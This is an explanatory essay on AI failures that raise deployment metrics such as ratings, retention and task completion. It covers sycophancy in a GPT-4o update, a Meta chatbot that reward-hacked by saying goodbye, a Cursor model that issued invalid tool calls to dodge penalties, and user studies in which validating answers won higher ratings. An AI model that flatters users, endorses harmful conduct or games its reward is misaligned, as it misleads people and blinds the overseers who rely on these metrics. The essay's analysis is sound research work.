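# AI failures that ratings, usage and completion metrics count as success

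## How deployed AI systems are measured and corrected

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after participants in a small trial seemed to like it. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. Four days after the release began, OpenAI was withdrawing it (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

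OpenAI later concluded that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the fault had probably helped the update to pass. This fault, called sycophancy, is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Most software faults make a product worse to use, so people complain or leave. Sycophancy is one of several faults that can instead make a product look better in its developer's metrics.

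Deployment metrics are numbers that a developer computes from real use of a released system, such as ratings, return rates, time spent or tasks completed. A metric-negative failure is harmful or faulty behaviour that lowers one of these numbers and so shows up as a problem. A metric-positive failure is behaviour that harms users or other people, or defeats the task, while raising a number that the developer uses to guide decisions.

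The difference matters for post-deployment correction, which means finding and fixing a system's faults after its release. Developers need it because pre-release tests use controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this point based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It also reports little agreement among practitioners on what to monitor or how.

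### What the metrics record and miss

No instrument directly measures whether a system benefited its users, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Craswell and Radlinski's post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* opens with the difficulty this caused Microsoft's search engineers, which is that once the learning system is powerful enough, the choice of proxy strongly affects the results people get.

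A thumbs up or thumbs down records one user's opinion of one answer at the moment of reading. Few users give one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied a similar signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, and found it on about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. Pop-up surveys may attract more complaints. A participant in workshops reported by Rao and colleagues expected most people to ignore such surveys and only unhappy users to answer. Ratings also miss whatever the user cannot judge, and a user may well be grateful for a confident wrong answer.

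In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. This removes the difference between generous and harsh raters, but it records only which answer the user preferred. If both answers are bad, the result doesn't show it.

Retention is the share of users who come back within a set time. Han and colleagues count a user as retained who is active between the eighth and fourteenth day after first using the chatbot. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the usual case for the measure: people return daily, weekly or monthly to a product that is useful enough to come back to. They may also return from habit or dependence, and the count is the same. Nor is retention an independent check on ratings. In Meta's data, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds of retention. For thumbs up the figure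 was 5%, and for thumbs down the odds were 7% lower. (These are correlations across users, with controls for such things as the number of first-day prompts. They do not establish that a model trained to draw more hearts would bring more people back.)

Time spent is harder to interpret. OpenAI rejects it as a measure of success because, it says, less time in the product often means the product worked. Similarly, a long search session may mean that the user is frustrated.

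Task completion matters most for agents, systems that carry out work with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Their developers rely on telemetry, the automatic record of what a deployed system did and the outcome logged. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues judge the coding model of the editor Cursor partly by whether its edits stay in the user's code and partly by how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. An edit may stay because it is right or because nobody has looked at it closely. A false completion occurs when an agent reports a task as done, or a log records it as done, but the agent has not done it as asked.

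Revenue can rise when search results get worse. A bug in a Bing experiment gave one group of users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% in that group and revenue per user by over 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked more relevant beside the poor results. At the time, query share and revenue were two of the executives' main long-term goals for Bing.

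The team's remedy was to take the misleading number apart:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot show an effect. Queries per session can rise because people fail to find things and can fall because they give up. That leaves sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues recommend as the key metric to raise, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. Developers also use some metrics to limit what they will accept for gains in others. Bing (2013) describes a test that required higher revenue per user without damage to the main engagement metrics. Adding links to advertisements raised revenue but worsened the user metrics, and the feature became acceptable only after the team made up for the extra space by reducing the average number of advertisements. Such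 a limit protects users only against harms that the limiting metric detects.

### Tests, holdouts and training

The Bing results came from an A/B test, an experiment in which a developer gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the metrics. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version or from a flaw in the measurement.

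Engineers have good reason to trust these tests over their own opinions. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were designed to improve. An organisation that knows its ideas fail this often will be reluctant, usually rightly, to let a colleague's unease overrule a positive result.

An ordinary A/B test misses effects that appear only after the test ends. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that the ads hurt both customers' long-term happiness and revenue. Developers can measure such slow effects with a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version for months. The drawback is that these users go without what the company believes to be an improvement.

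Developers also use user data to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines many such signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April 2025 update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test of the finished model also included these ratings among its metrics.

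Developers can use the same data to train a model and to evaluate it. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a chatbot's answer was to receive a heart reaction. They used its predictions to forecast how new chatbot versions would do with users, and over ten versions the forecasts correlated with the real changes at 0.95. They then used the predictions as a reward signal in training the chatbot, alongside others for helpfulness and safety, and counted hearts in an A/B test to see whether the training had worked.

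The version of the chatbot with the strongest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or about 28 more per 100,000 messages, but its average helpfulness score, given by a separate model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. This happened because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to carry a heart. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing the task as intended. The number of hearts alone would have given them no reason to suspect a problem. They found it by reading replies from the different versions and measured it by counting how many contained "bye".

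Cursor runs the loop much faster, with a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues argue that live feedback makes reward hacking easier to catch, because hacks are less likely to get past real users with work to do than past a benchmark, and each attempt serves as a bug report. They say this depends on the reward capturing what users want.

### The correction sequence

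When a fault in a released AI system changes a monitored signal, someone investigates, and the developer chooses a fix, tests it against the metrics and ships it.

On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to its coding agent, Claude Code, that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug had passed code review, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product, and investigators needed over a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic released the fix on 10 April and credits specific user reports with making it possible. An episode in 2025 had taken longer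 to surface. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that complaints began in early August, looked at first like normal variation in feedback, and led to an investigation only late in the month.

Those faults annoyed people, and correcting them still took weeks. A fault that raises the metric can slip through at every step:

1. The fault occurs. If it is already present in the trial before release, it counts in the new version's favour, and the developer ships it as an improvement.
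2. A signal moves, but upwards. A team that watches for drops sees none, and contented users send no reports.
3. Someone would have to investigate good news. Each of the puzzles that Kohavi and colleagues solved took several people weeks or months. One participant in the workshops held for Rao and colleagues found it unclear what the plan was even once monitoring had detected an anomaly.
4. The developer chooses a fix. Removing the behaviour means giving up the gain that came with it, so a milder version that keeps some of both is tempting.
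5. The developer tests the fix against the same metrics, and it looks like a loss. Suppose Bing's bug had been part of the live product. A test of the repair would have shown revenue per user falling by about 23% and queries per user by about 9%. Some losses of this sort are temporary: *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) warns that a poor first response to a new system does not mean that users will reject it in the long run. A short test cannot tell the two apart.
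6. The fix ships only if someone with the authority to do so accepts the recorded loss. Later candidates then compete with the repaired version, and a change that brings the fault back will look like progress.

Bing's engineers recognized the problem because anyone who looked at the search results could see that they were bad. Subtler faults are harder to notice by looking at the output.

### Faults that lower, leave or raise the metrics

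Faults can lower the metrics, leave them unchanged or raise them. The forgetful coding agent's fault lowers them, at least once complaints count as a metric. A fault may leave them unchanged because it harms people who are not users and give no ratings. The harm may also be spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single person could observe it, a case Rao and colleagues take from the literature on incident reporting. Faults that raise the metrics are metric-positive failures.

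Whether a failure counts as a success depends on the metric and the period measured. Amazon's pop-ups raised revenue over weeks but lowered it over a longer period. A bug in Bing raised queries per user, but Kohavi and colleagues expected that customers would have drifted to competitors if it had continued.

A fault in data collection can make ratings rise even when users' experience hasn't changed. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss*, a 2019 paper, describes a test of a new screen on which Skype asked users how satisfied they were. A bug kept the new version from submitting poor ratings, so the remaining ratings, taken at face value, would have made the new screen look better than it was.

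Faults that leave a metric unchanged can spread too, if the metric is also used in training. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which its model had issued an invalid command to a tool. On tasks the model was likely to fail, an honest attempt tended to bring a penalty that an invalid command avoided, so training made invalid commands more common. Jackson and colleagues stopped this by counting invalid commands as failures.

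### Unseen, outvoted and intended failures

Failures that raise a metric differ in what the developer knows about them. A failure is unseen when the developer does not know of it. It is outvoted when people inside the company know of it or suspect it, but the company goes by the metrics instead. It is intended when the developer wants the behaviour because it raises the metric.

Poor search results that raise revenue could be an unseen, outvoted or deliberate failure. The failure would be unseen if the company looked only at revenue, and outvoted if its engineers objected but were overruled because revenue had risen. It would be deliberate if the company's real goal were the short-term numbers. Kohavi and colleagues dismiss this possibility, noting that Bing would then degrade its results on purpose. Users would get the same results and the dashboard would show the same curve in all three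 cases, so an outsider needs internal documents or testimony to distinguish them. Amazon's pop-ups look outvoted, since Linden describes staff who were able to remove them only once they had long-term figures. The GPT-4o update was partly unseen, because nobody had flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and partly outvoted, because some testers had said the model felt slightly off but OpenAI released it based on positive signals from users.

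Better measurement helps against failures that nobody has noticed, but it helps much less when the developer has seen the failure and would rather keep a favorable metric than fix it.

An AI system can misbehave in these ways without having intentions. "Misbehaviour" here means behaviour that harms people or defeats the task, whatever its cause. A training rule that penalised failed attempts and ignored invalid commands is enough to explain why Jackson and colleagues' model broke its tool calls. They write that it "figured out" how to avoid penalties and broke the calls "deliberately", which is convenient shorthand. Bing's bug involved no learned strategy, and revenue per user still rose by over 30%.

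## Why choosing updates by a metric keeps the faults that raise it

Bing's bug raised revenue by accident. Such accidents become routine when a developer ships every update that raises a metric, because this rule stops harmful changes that lower the metric but lets through those that raise it. A small model shows which quantities determine whether the rule still does more good than harm.

### The launch decision

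Suppose a company builds many candidate updates to a chatbot and runs an A/B test on each. For each update, V is the change in real usefulness, such as from more accurate answers, and S is the change in appeal that does not help the user, such as from more flattery. Across the candidates, V and S are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations σ_V and σ_S.

The metric responds to both:

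M = V + S

Welfare, meaning what the update does for users' real interests, is

W = V − cS

The constant c is the harm that comes with each unit of empty appeal, such as flattery. Flattery is harmless if c is 0, and each unit of it cancels a unit of usefulness if c is 1.

The company observes only M. When two independent normal variables with mean zero add up to a known total, the expected contribution of each is proportional to its variance:

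E[V | M = m] = m σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_S²)

E[S | M = m] = m σ_S² / (σ_V² + σ_S²)

Subtracting c times the second line from the first gives the expected welfare of an update that scored m:

E[W | M = m] = m (σ_V² − cσ_S²) / (σ_V² + σ_S²)

Set c = 1 and σ_V = 1. If σ_S is 0.5, the factor that multiplies m is (1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6, so an update that raises the metric by one unit raises welfare by 0.6 on average. If σ_S is 2, the factor is (1 − 4) / (1 + 4) = −0.6, so the company harms users on average even though it follows the same launch rule.

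In the harmful case, an update that scores 5 has an expected usefulness of 1 and an expected empty appeal of 4, so its expected welfare is −3. It is still more useful than the average candidate. A team that checked would find that high-scoring updates gave more accurate answers.

These are averages. About 30% of the updates that raise the metric still lower welfare when the factor is 0.6, and about 70% do when it is −0.6.

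When the factor is negative, expected welfare falls as the measured gain m rises, so a company that demands a bigger gain before launch picks worse updates. Testing on more users removes random noise from M, but noise only adds to the denominator, so removing it cannot change the factor's sign. The sign changes where cσ_S² equals σ_V², and σ_S may grow as models get better at producing pleasing answers.

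Treating V and S as independent is a simplification, since a clearer answer may be both more useful and more pleasant. If they are correlated and c = 1, the correlation changes the size of the factor but not its sign. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general formula for a goal and an error that are correlated normal variables. Their coefficient equals the factor above when W is the goal and (1 + c)S is the error. They prove that raising the metric also raises the goal if the goal varies more than the error. The helpful case meets this condition, with variances of 1.25 for the goal and 1 for the error, but the harmful case does not, since its variances are 5 and 16.

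### What survives correction

After launch, the developer usually finds and fixes faults faster when a metric has dropped. Suppose a product has 100 faults at release and gains no new ones. Each month the developer fixes a constant proportion of the remaining faults of each kind.

| Effect of the fault on the metric | Faults at release | Fix rate per month | Left after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
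| Lowers it | 60 | 50% | 60 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.9 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 25 | 10% | 25 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 13.3 |
| Raises it | 15 | 2% | 15 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 13.3 |

The total falls from 100 to about 27.5, so the product is much better. But faults that raise the metric now make up about 48% of what remains, up from 15%. A developer who looked only at the faults that lower the metric would see 98% of them gone.

The inputs are illustrative, not taken from any company's records. The result hardly depends on the 60 faults in the top row. With 120 of them, the final share of metric-raising faults would be 47%, and with 30 it would be 49%. The result depends much more on how quickly the developer fixes faults that leave the metric unchanged. If the developer fixed 25% of those each month, the metric-raising share would reach 71%, and at 2% it would reach only 37%. Fixing 10% of the metric-raising faults each month, instead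 of 2%, would hold their share to 36%.

Whatever the starting numbers, the share of metric-raising faults grows as long as the developer fixes them more slowly than other faults. If the developer fixed both kinds at the same rate, the share would stay at 15%.

Real products also acquire new faults. If these arrive every month in the same proportions of 60, 25 and 15, the number of each kind eventually settles at its monthly arrivals divided by its fix rate, and the metric-raising share approaches 67%. (This is a share of faults, which is not the same as a share of harm. A single fault may do more damage than all the others together.)

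### Goodhart's law and its variants

The launch example is a case of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary economics that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

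*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. The highest-scoring updates score well partly because of noise, so they turn out worse than their scores suggest, but on average they are still better than a random pick. This is the launch example with c = 0, where the factor shrinks as σ_S grows but never becomes negative. A critique of these categories, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, doubts that the original law was about this variant at all. The doubt has some merit, since a metric that is merely noisy wastes effort without harming anyone.

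The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range where the link between metric and goal was observed. For example, a developer might find that slightly warmer answers are more helpful in ordinary conversations, but those conversations would provide no data on a chatbot that praises everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional errors as the easiest to correct, because a statistician can discount high scores in advance. It describes extremal errors as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

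In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the developer changes something that occurs alongside the goal but doesn't cause it. Meta's chatbot did this with goodbyes, which tended to occur alongside heart reactions from users, but adding more goodbyes did not make the conversations better.

In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals respond to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, perhaps a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A video maker who learns what a recommender system promotes can distort its metric in a similar way. The variants often occur together.

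### Why appeal can cost usefulness

The launch example led to harm because it assumed that appeal makes users worse off by some amount, c. If c were usually zero, metric-positive failures would be rare, but work in computer science and economics gives reasons to expect it to be positive.

One reason is that products must divide limited screen space and user attention among different qualities. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people want more of several attributes, but a constraint prevents them from having more of all of them at once. A machine then optimises a proxy that includes only some of those attributes.

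Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two, especially well-being, are hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 units each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 17.6. As the optimiser shifts resources towards the proxy, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1. A team that compared the proxy with utility early on would have seen both rising.

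Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes. Name any level of utility, however low. Full optimisation of any continuous proxy that leaves out an attribute, and that rises with each attribute it includes, ends below that level if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact, for every level of utility.) Diminishing returns to each attribute tend to ensure this.
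- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Where it has a floor, as the diversity of a feed does, the loss is limited.

The theorem also assumes an optimiser that continues until the proxy cannot rise any further. A team that ships a few changes a month may stop long before that.

Economists study the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for a worker whose actions the employer cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying a reward for an AI system as a closely related problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Because the worker's effort is limited, a bonus for a measured task makes the worker try harder at it but also draws attention away from the rest. Critics of paying teachers by their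 pupils' test scores made this argument, fearing that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

With one measured and one unmeasured task, and no error in the measurement, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome one task becomes as the worker puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. The best bonus is smaller, or even negative, when the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and larger when they support each other (C₁₂ is negative).

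Under stronger assumptions the best bonus is exactly zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that:

- the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part
- an hour of attention to one part is an hour lost to the other
- the builder will do some work willingly without a bonus

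Any bonus for speed then moves all the builder's attention to speed and destroys the value of the job. A fixed wage does better.

This applies fairly directly to a product team whose promotions depend on a retention figure, but less well to training a model. A conscientious employee on a salary still does the unmeasured work, whereas if one reward signal is dropped from training, the remaining signals determine the model's behaviour. The qualities of an answer also don't always compete. If fact-checking makes answers both more accurate and better liked, rewarding high ratings also improves accuracy.

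### When users' choices reveal what is good for them

Return visits and high ratings show what users value only if users choose what they would want on reflection. An economist might make that assumption and object to dividing a chatbot's appeal into useful and empty, since an analyst who calls some of it empty is putting his own taste above the users'. The objection has weight, given how often Microsoft's engineers misjudged their own ideas.

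In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when users' choices don't match what they want. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

In their model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. The user's reflective side gains v on average from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability q that it wants to go on. Every item also costs k, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive side reacts to the item just seen and, with probability p, carries the user on to the next one whatever the reflective side wants. For a user who visits at all, this gives

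expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit per session = (v − k)/(1 − q) − pk/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the later items, which take time and bring no benefit.

Let v = 3, k = 1 and q = 0.5. With no impulsive side (p = 0), the user sees 2 items and gains 4. If the platform raises p to 0.75 by making its content more compulsive, the user sees 5 items and gains 1. At p = 0.8, the user sees 6 items and gains nothing. Above 0.8, the reflective side foresees a loss and the user stops visiting. Engagement therefore rises until p reaches 0.8, then drops to zero.

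Suppose the platform improves its content instead, leaving p at 0 and raising q to 0.8. The user again sees 5 items but gains 10. Sessions of the same length can therefore bring a benefit of 1 or 10, and a platform that observes only their length cannot tell which. This problem arises even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants to do its best for users.

The objection holds in this model when the impulsive side has little influence and all content has roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement then gives users nearly the greatest benefit available. Both conditions matter. Even when users never act on impulse, engagement is a poor measure of benefit if some content holds them for longer but gives them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. For the objection to hold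 outside the model, users must also be able to judge what they received, and the consequences must fall only on them.

People decide whether to visit with their reflective side, so visits give information that session length doesn't. This gives some support to Kohavi and colleagues' preference for sessions per user. When people differ in what else they could do with their time, more compulsive content drives some of them away while the rest stay longer, and a count of active users would show the loss. These counts are a weaker check when people come across the content without deciding to visit, for example when a friend shares a video on another site.

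Surveys are another check, though they yield far less data than behaviour does. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using them to test whether engagement is a good guide for a given kind of content, and relying on engagement only where it is. Their model of media feeds is theoretical and assumes that users' tastes are fixed. It could plausibly be extended to chatbots, where the next item is a reply to what the user has just written, but they don't prove that it applies there.

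### When a roughly right metric is enough

Nobody has a perfect measure of welfare, but a roughly accurate metric can still be useful. In the launch example, a factor of 0.6 is better than picking updates at random, and choosing by the metric remains better as long as cσ_S² is smaller than σ_V². Relying on a rough metric becomes less safe as selection gets stricter, because the metric can be accurate for most candidates and wrong for the few that score highest.

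El-Mhamdi and Hoang study whether a metric that equals the goal plus an independent error still correlates with the goal among the top scorers. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation fades very slowly. By their approximation, a developer could pick roughly the best candidate in 50 billion if the overall correlation between metric and goal were 0.99.

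The limits are far tighter if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. At a correlation of 0.99, choosing more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. At 0.9 the limit is the top 49%, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. At Microsoft's success rate of a third, a company that ships only the ideas that improve their metric is choosing the top third, which is narrower than 49%.

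Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of whether the errors in ratings or retention have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users can create heavy tails. If so, tests on a fixed set of past data would miss the problem. Choosing updates by a metric can still go wrong when the tails are thin. The launch example used only normal distributions, and its factor still turned negative because the error itself harmed users.

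A rough metric is also safer when the developer revises it in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising a proxy built from the attributes people currently care about most raises utility at first, if the optimiser gives up other attributes only in exchange for gains in the proxy. People then have to update the proxy before utility stops rising, so the system must not change the world faster than they can react. Alternatively, the system could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy would be a gain in utility. Bing's limits on engagement losses are a partial version of this.

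In the model of revision, the person who updates the proxy can see the whole state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out. A developer who follows a product mainly through its metrics can't, and has to find what the metrics leave out some other way, as Han and colleagues did by reading their chatbot's replies.

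## Why users rate flattering and validating answers highly

In the launch example, the harm came from empty appeal. Much of a chatbot's empty appeal comes from agreeing with users, for example by telling them that they are right or that their plan is sound. Researchers have measured how much people favour such answers, how training on that preference shapes a chatbot's behaviour, and how people judge their own conduct after receiving these answers.

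### From a rating to a disposition

Agreement gets from users' ratings into a model's behaviour in four steps:

1. People approve of answers that agree with them slightly more often than of equally good answers that don't.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these judgements. They don't record why people approved, so the reward model's scores rise with agreement, deserved or not.
3. Reinforcement learning on these scores makes the chatbot agree more often, even with users who would have welcomed a correction.
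4. The new version gets better ratings in its A/B test, so the developer ships it. Its conversations supply the ratings for the next round.

A slight preference in step 1 can become a strong tendency by step 3. Reward models usually turn choices into scores in such a way that the odds of people choosing one answer over another equal e raised to the difference between the two scores. If people choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the difference is ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.241. Training then typically maximises the score minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the starting model. At the optimum,

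new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(0.241/β)

Suppose the model agreed in 20% of cases before training, which means odds of 0.25. With a heavy penalty (β = 0.5), it agrees in 29% of cases afterwards. With a light one (β = 0.1), it agrees in 74%. Five rounds with the heavy penalty, each starting from the previous round's model, also end at 74%, although users' preference has stayed at 56% throughout. (This assumes that the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally good, and that no other reward signal, such as one for correctness, pulls the other way.)

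### How strong the preference is

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a preference of 56% is about the largest effect of any single feature of an answer. The paper tested five assistants of the time and found all of them sycophantic. For example, when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

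To test whether human feedback contributes to sycophancy, Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which paid crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose an answer, with the other features held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer.

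Raters therefore favour both agreement and truth, and when the two conflict, their choice depends partly on whether they can tell what is true. In a second test, crowdworkers read a user's misconception and chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed it and one that corrected and explained it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. These raters did not hold the misconception themselves and could not look anything up, so the test measured how well they could spot an error rather than how much they enjoyed being agreed with. The reward model used for Claude 2 did no better on the hardest misconceptions, scoring the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time.

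Step 3 is also less certain than the calculation suggests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate answers reduced some forms of sycophancy. Reinforcement learning increased others, including praising work that the user said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute too.

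A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), questions how general the preference is. The researchers, most of them at Meta, distinguished between agreement with user claims that deserved it and agreement with claims that didn't. They examined HH-RLHF and two other sets of human choices. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people comparing different chatbots' answers on a public site. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

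The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
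| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. That seems right for the average comparison, since the most common result in all three datasets was that the two answers were equally validating.

The Chatbot Arena results are the most relevant to deployment metrics because the voters are real users of a live service. In that data, the preference for validation was strongest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. It also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for claims of little consequence to 16.3 for those of great consequence, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank as the stakes rose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters on an open site may pick the answer they personally like, while annotators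 recruited to study values may judge more deliberately. People who click a thumbs-up button probably also choose what they personally like. A language model did the grading, and it matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items.

Removing flattering examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on preferred and rejected answers written by two other models. When only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time, so the overt examples mostly trained the model against sycophancy. The model became sycophantic anyway. The paper suggests this came from a faint signal spread across many examples, none of which a reviewer would flag.

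Pressure to flatter can also come from language models, which many developers now use to score answers against written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness or empathy, undeserved agreement was about three percentage points higher than with criteria that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

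### What validation does to people who like it

People could prefer validation without being worse off for it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both people's preference for validating AI answers and the effects of those answers.

Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 questions and statements about personal situations. They counted how often the answers affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do. On average, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. For general advice questions the figure was 48%, apparently in percentage points, since the paper reports it as the difference from a human rate of 39%.

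General advice is a weak test, because affirming a sensible plan does no harm. A better test uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On average, the models also endorsed 47% of statements that described harmful acts, including forging a signature.

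Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users about as often as commercial models do, and another to avoid endorsing them.

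After the live conversation, participants who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where endorsed participants rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, half of the endorsed participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

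Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. After the live chat, participants also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. A developer who saw only these ratings would ship the endorsing version.

Participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". This helps explain why ratings don't reveal flattery, since people can't mark an answer down for flattery they mistook for a neutral opinion. Labelling the reply as AI-written made people trust it less and rate it lower, but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. The other person in the quarrel, who may be owed an apology, doesn't rate the answer.

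The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from disliking criticism rather than liking praise. Endorsement would raise a thumbs-up count in either case. Participants reported only whether they intended to return, and nobody checked whether they did.

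### Ratings in real conversations

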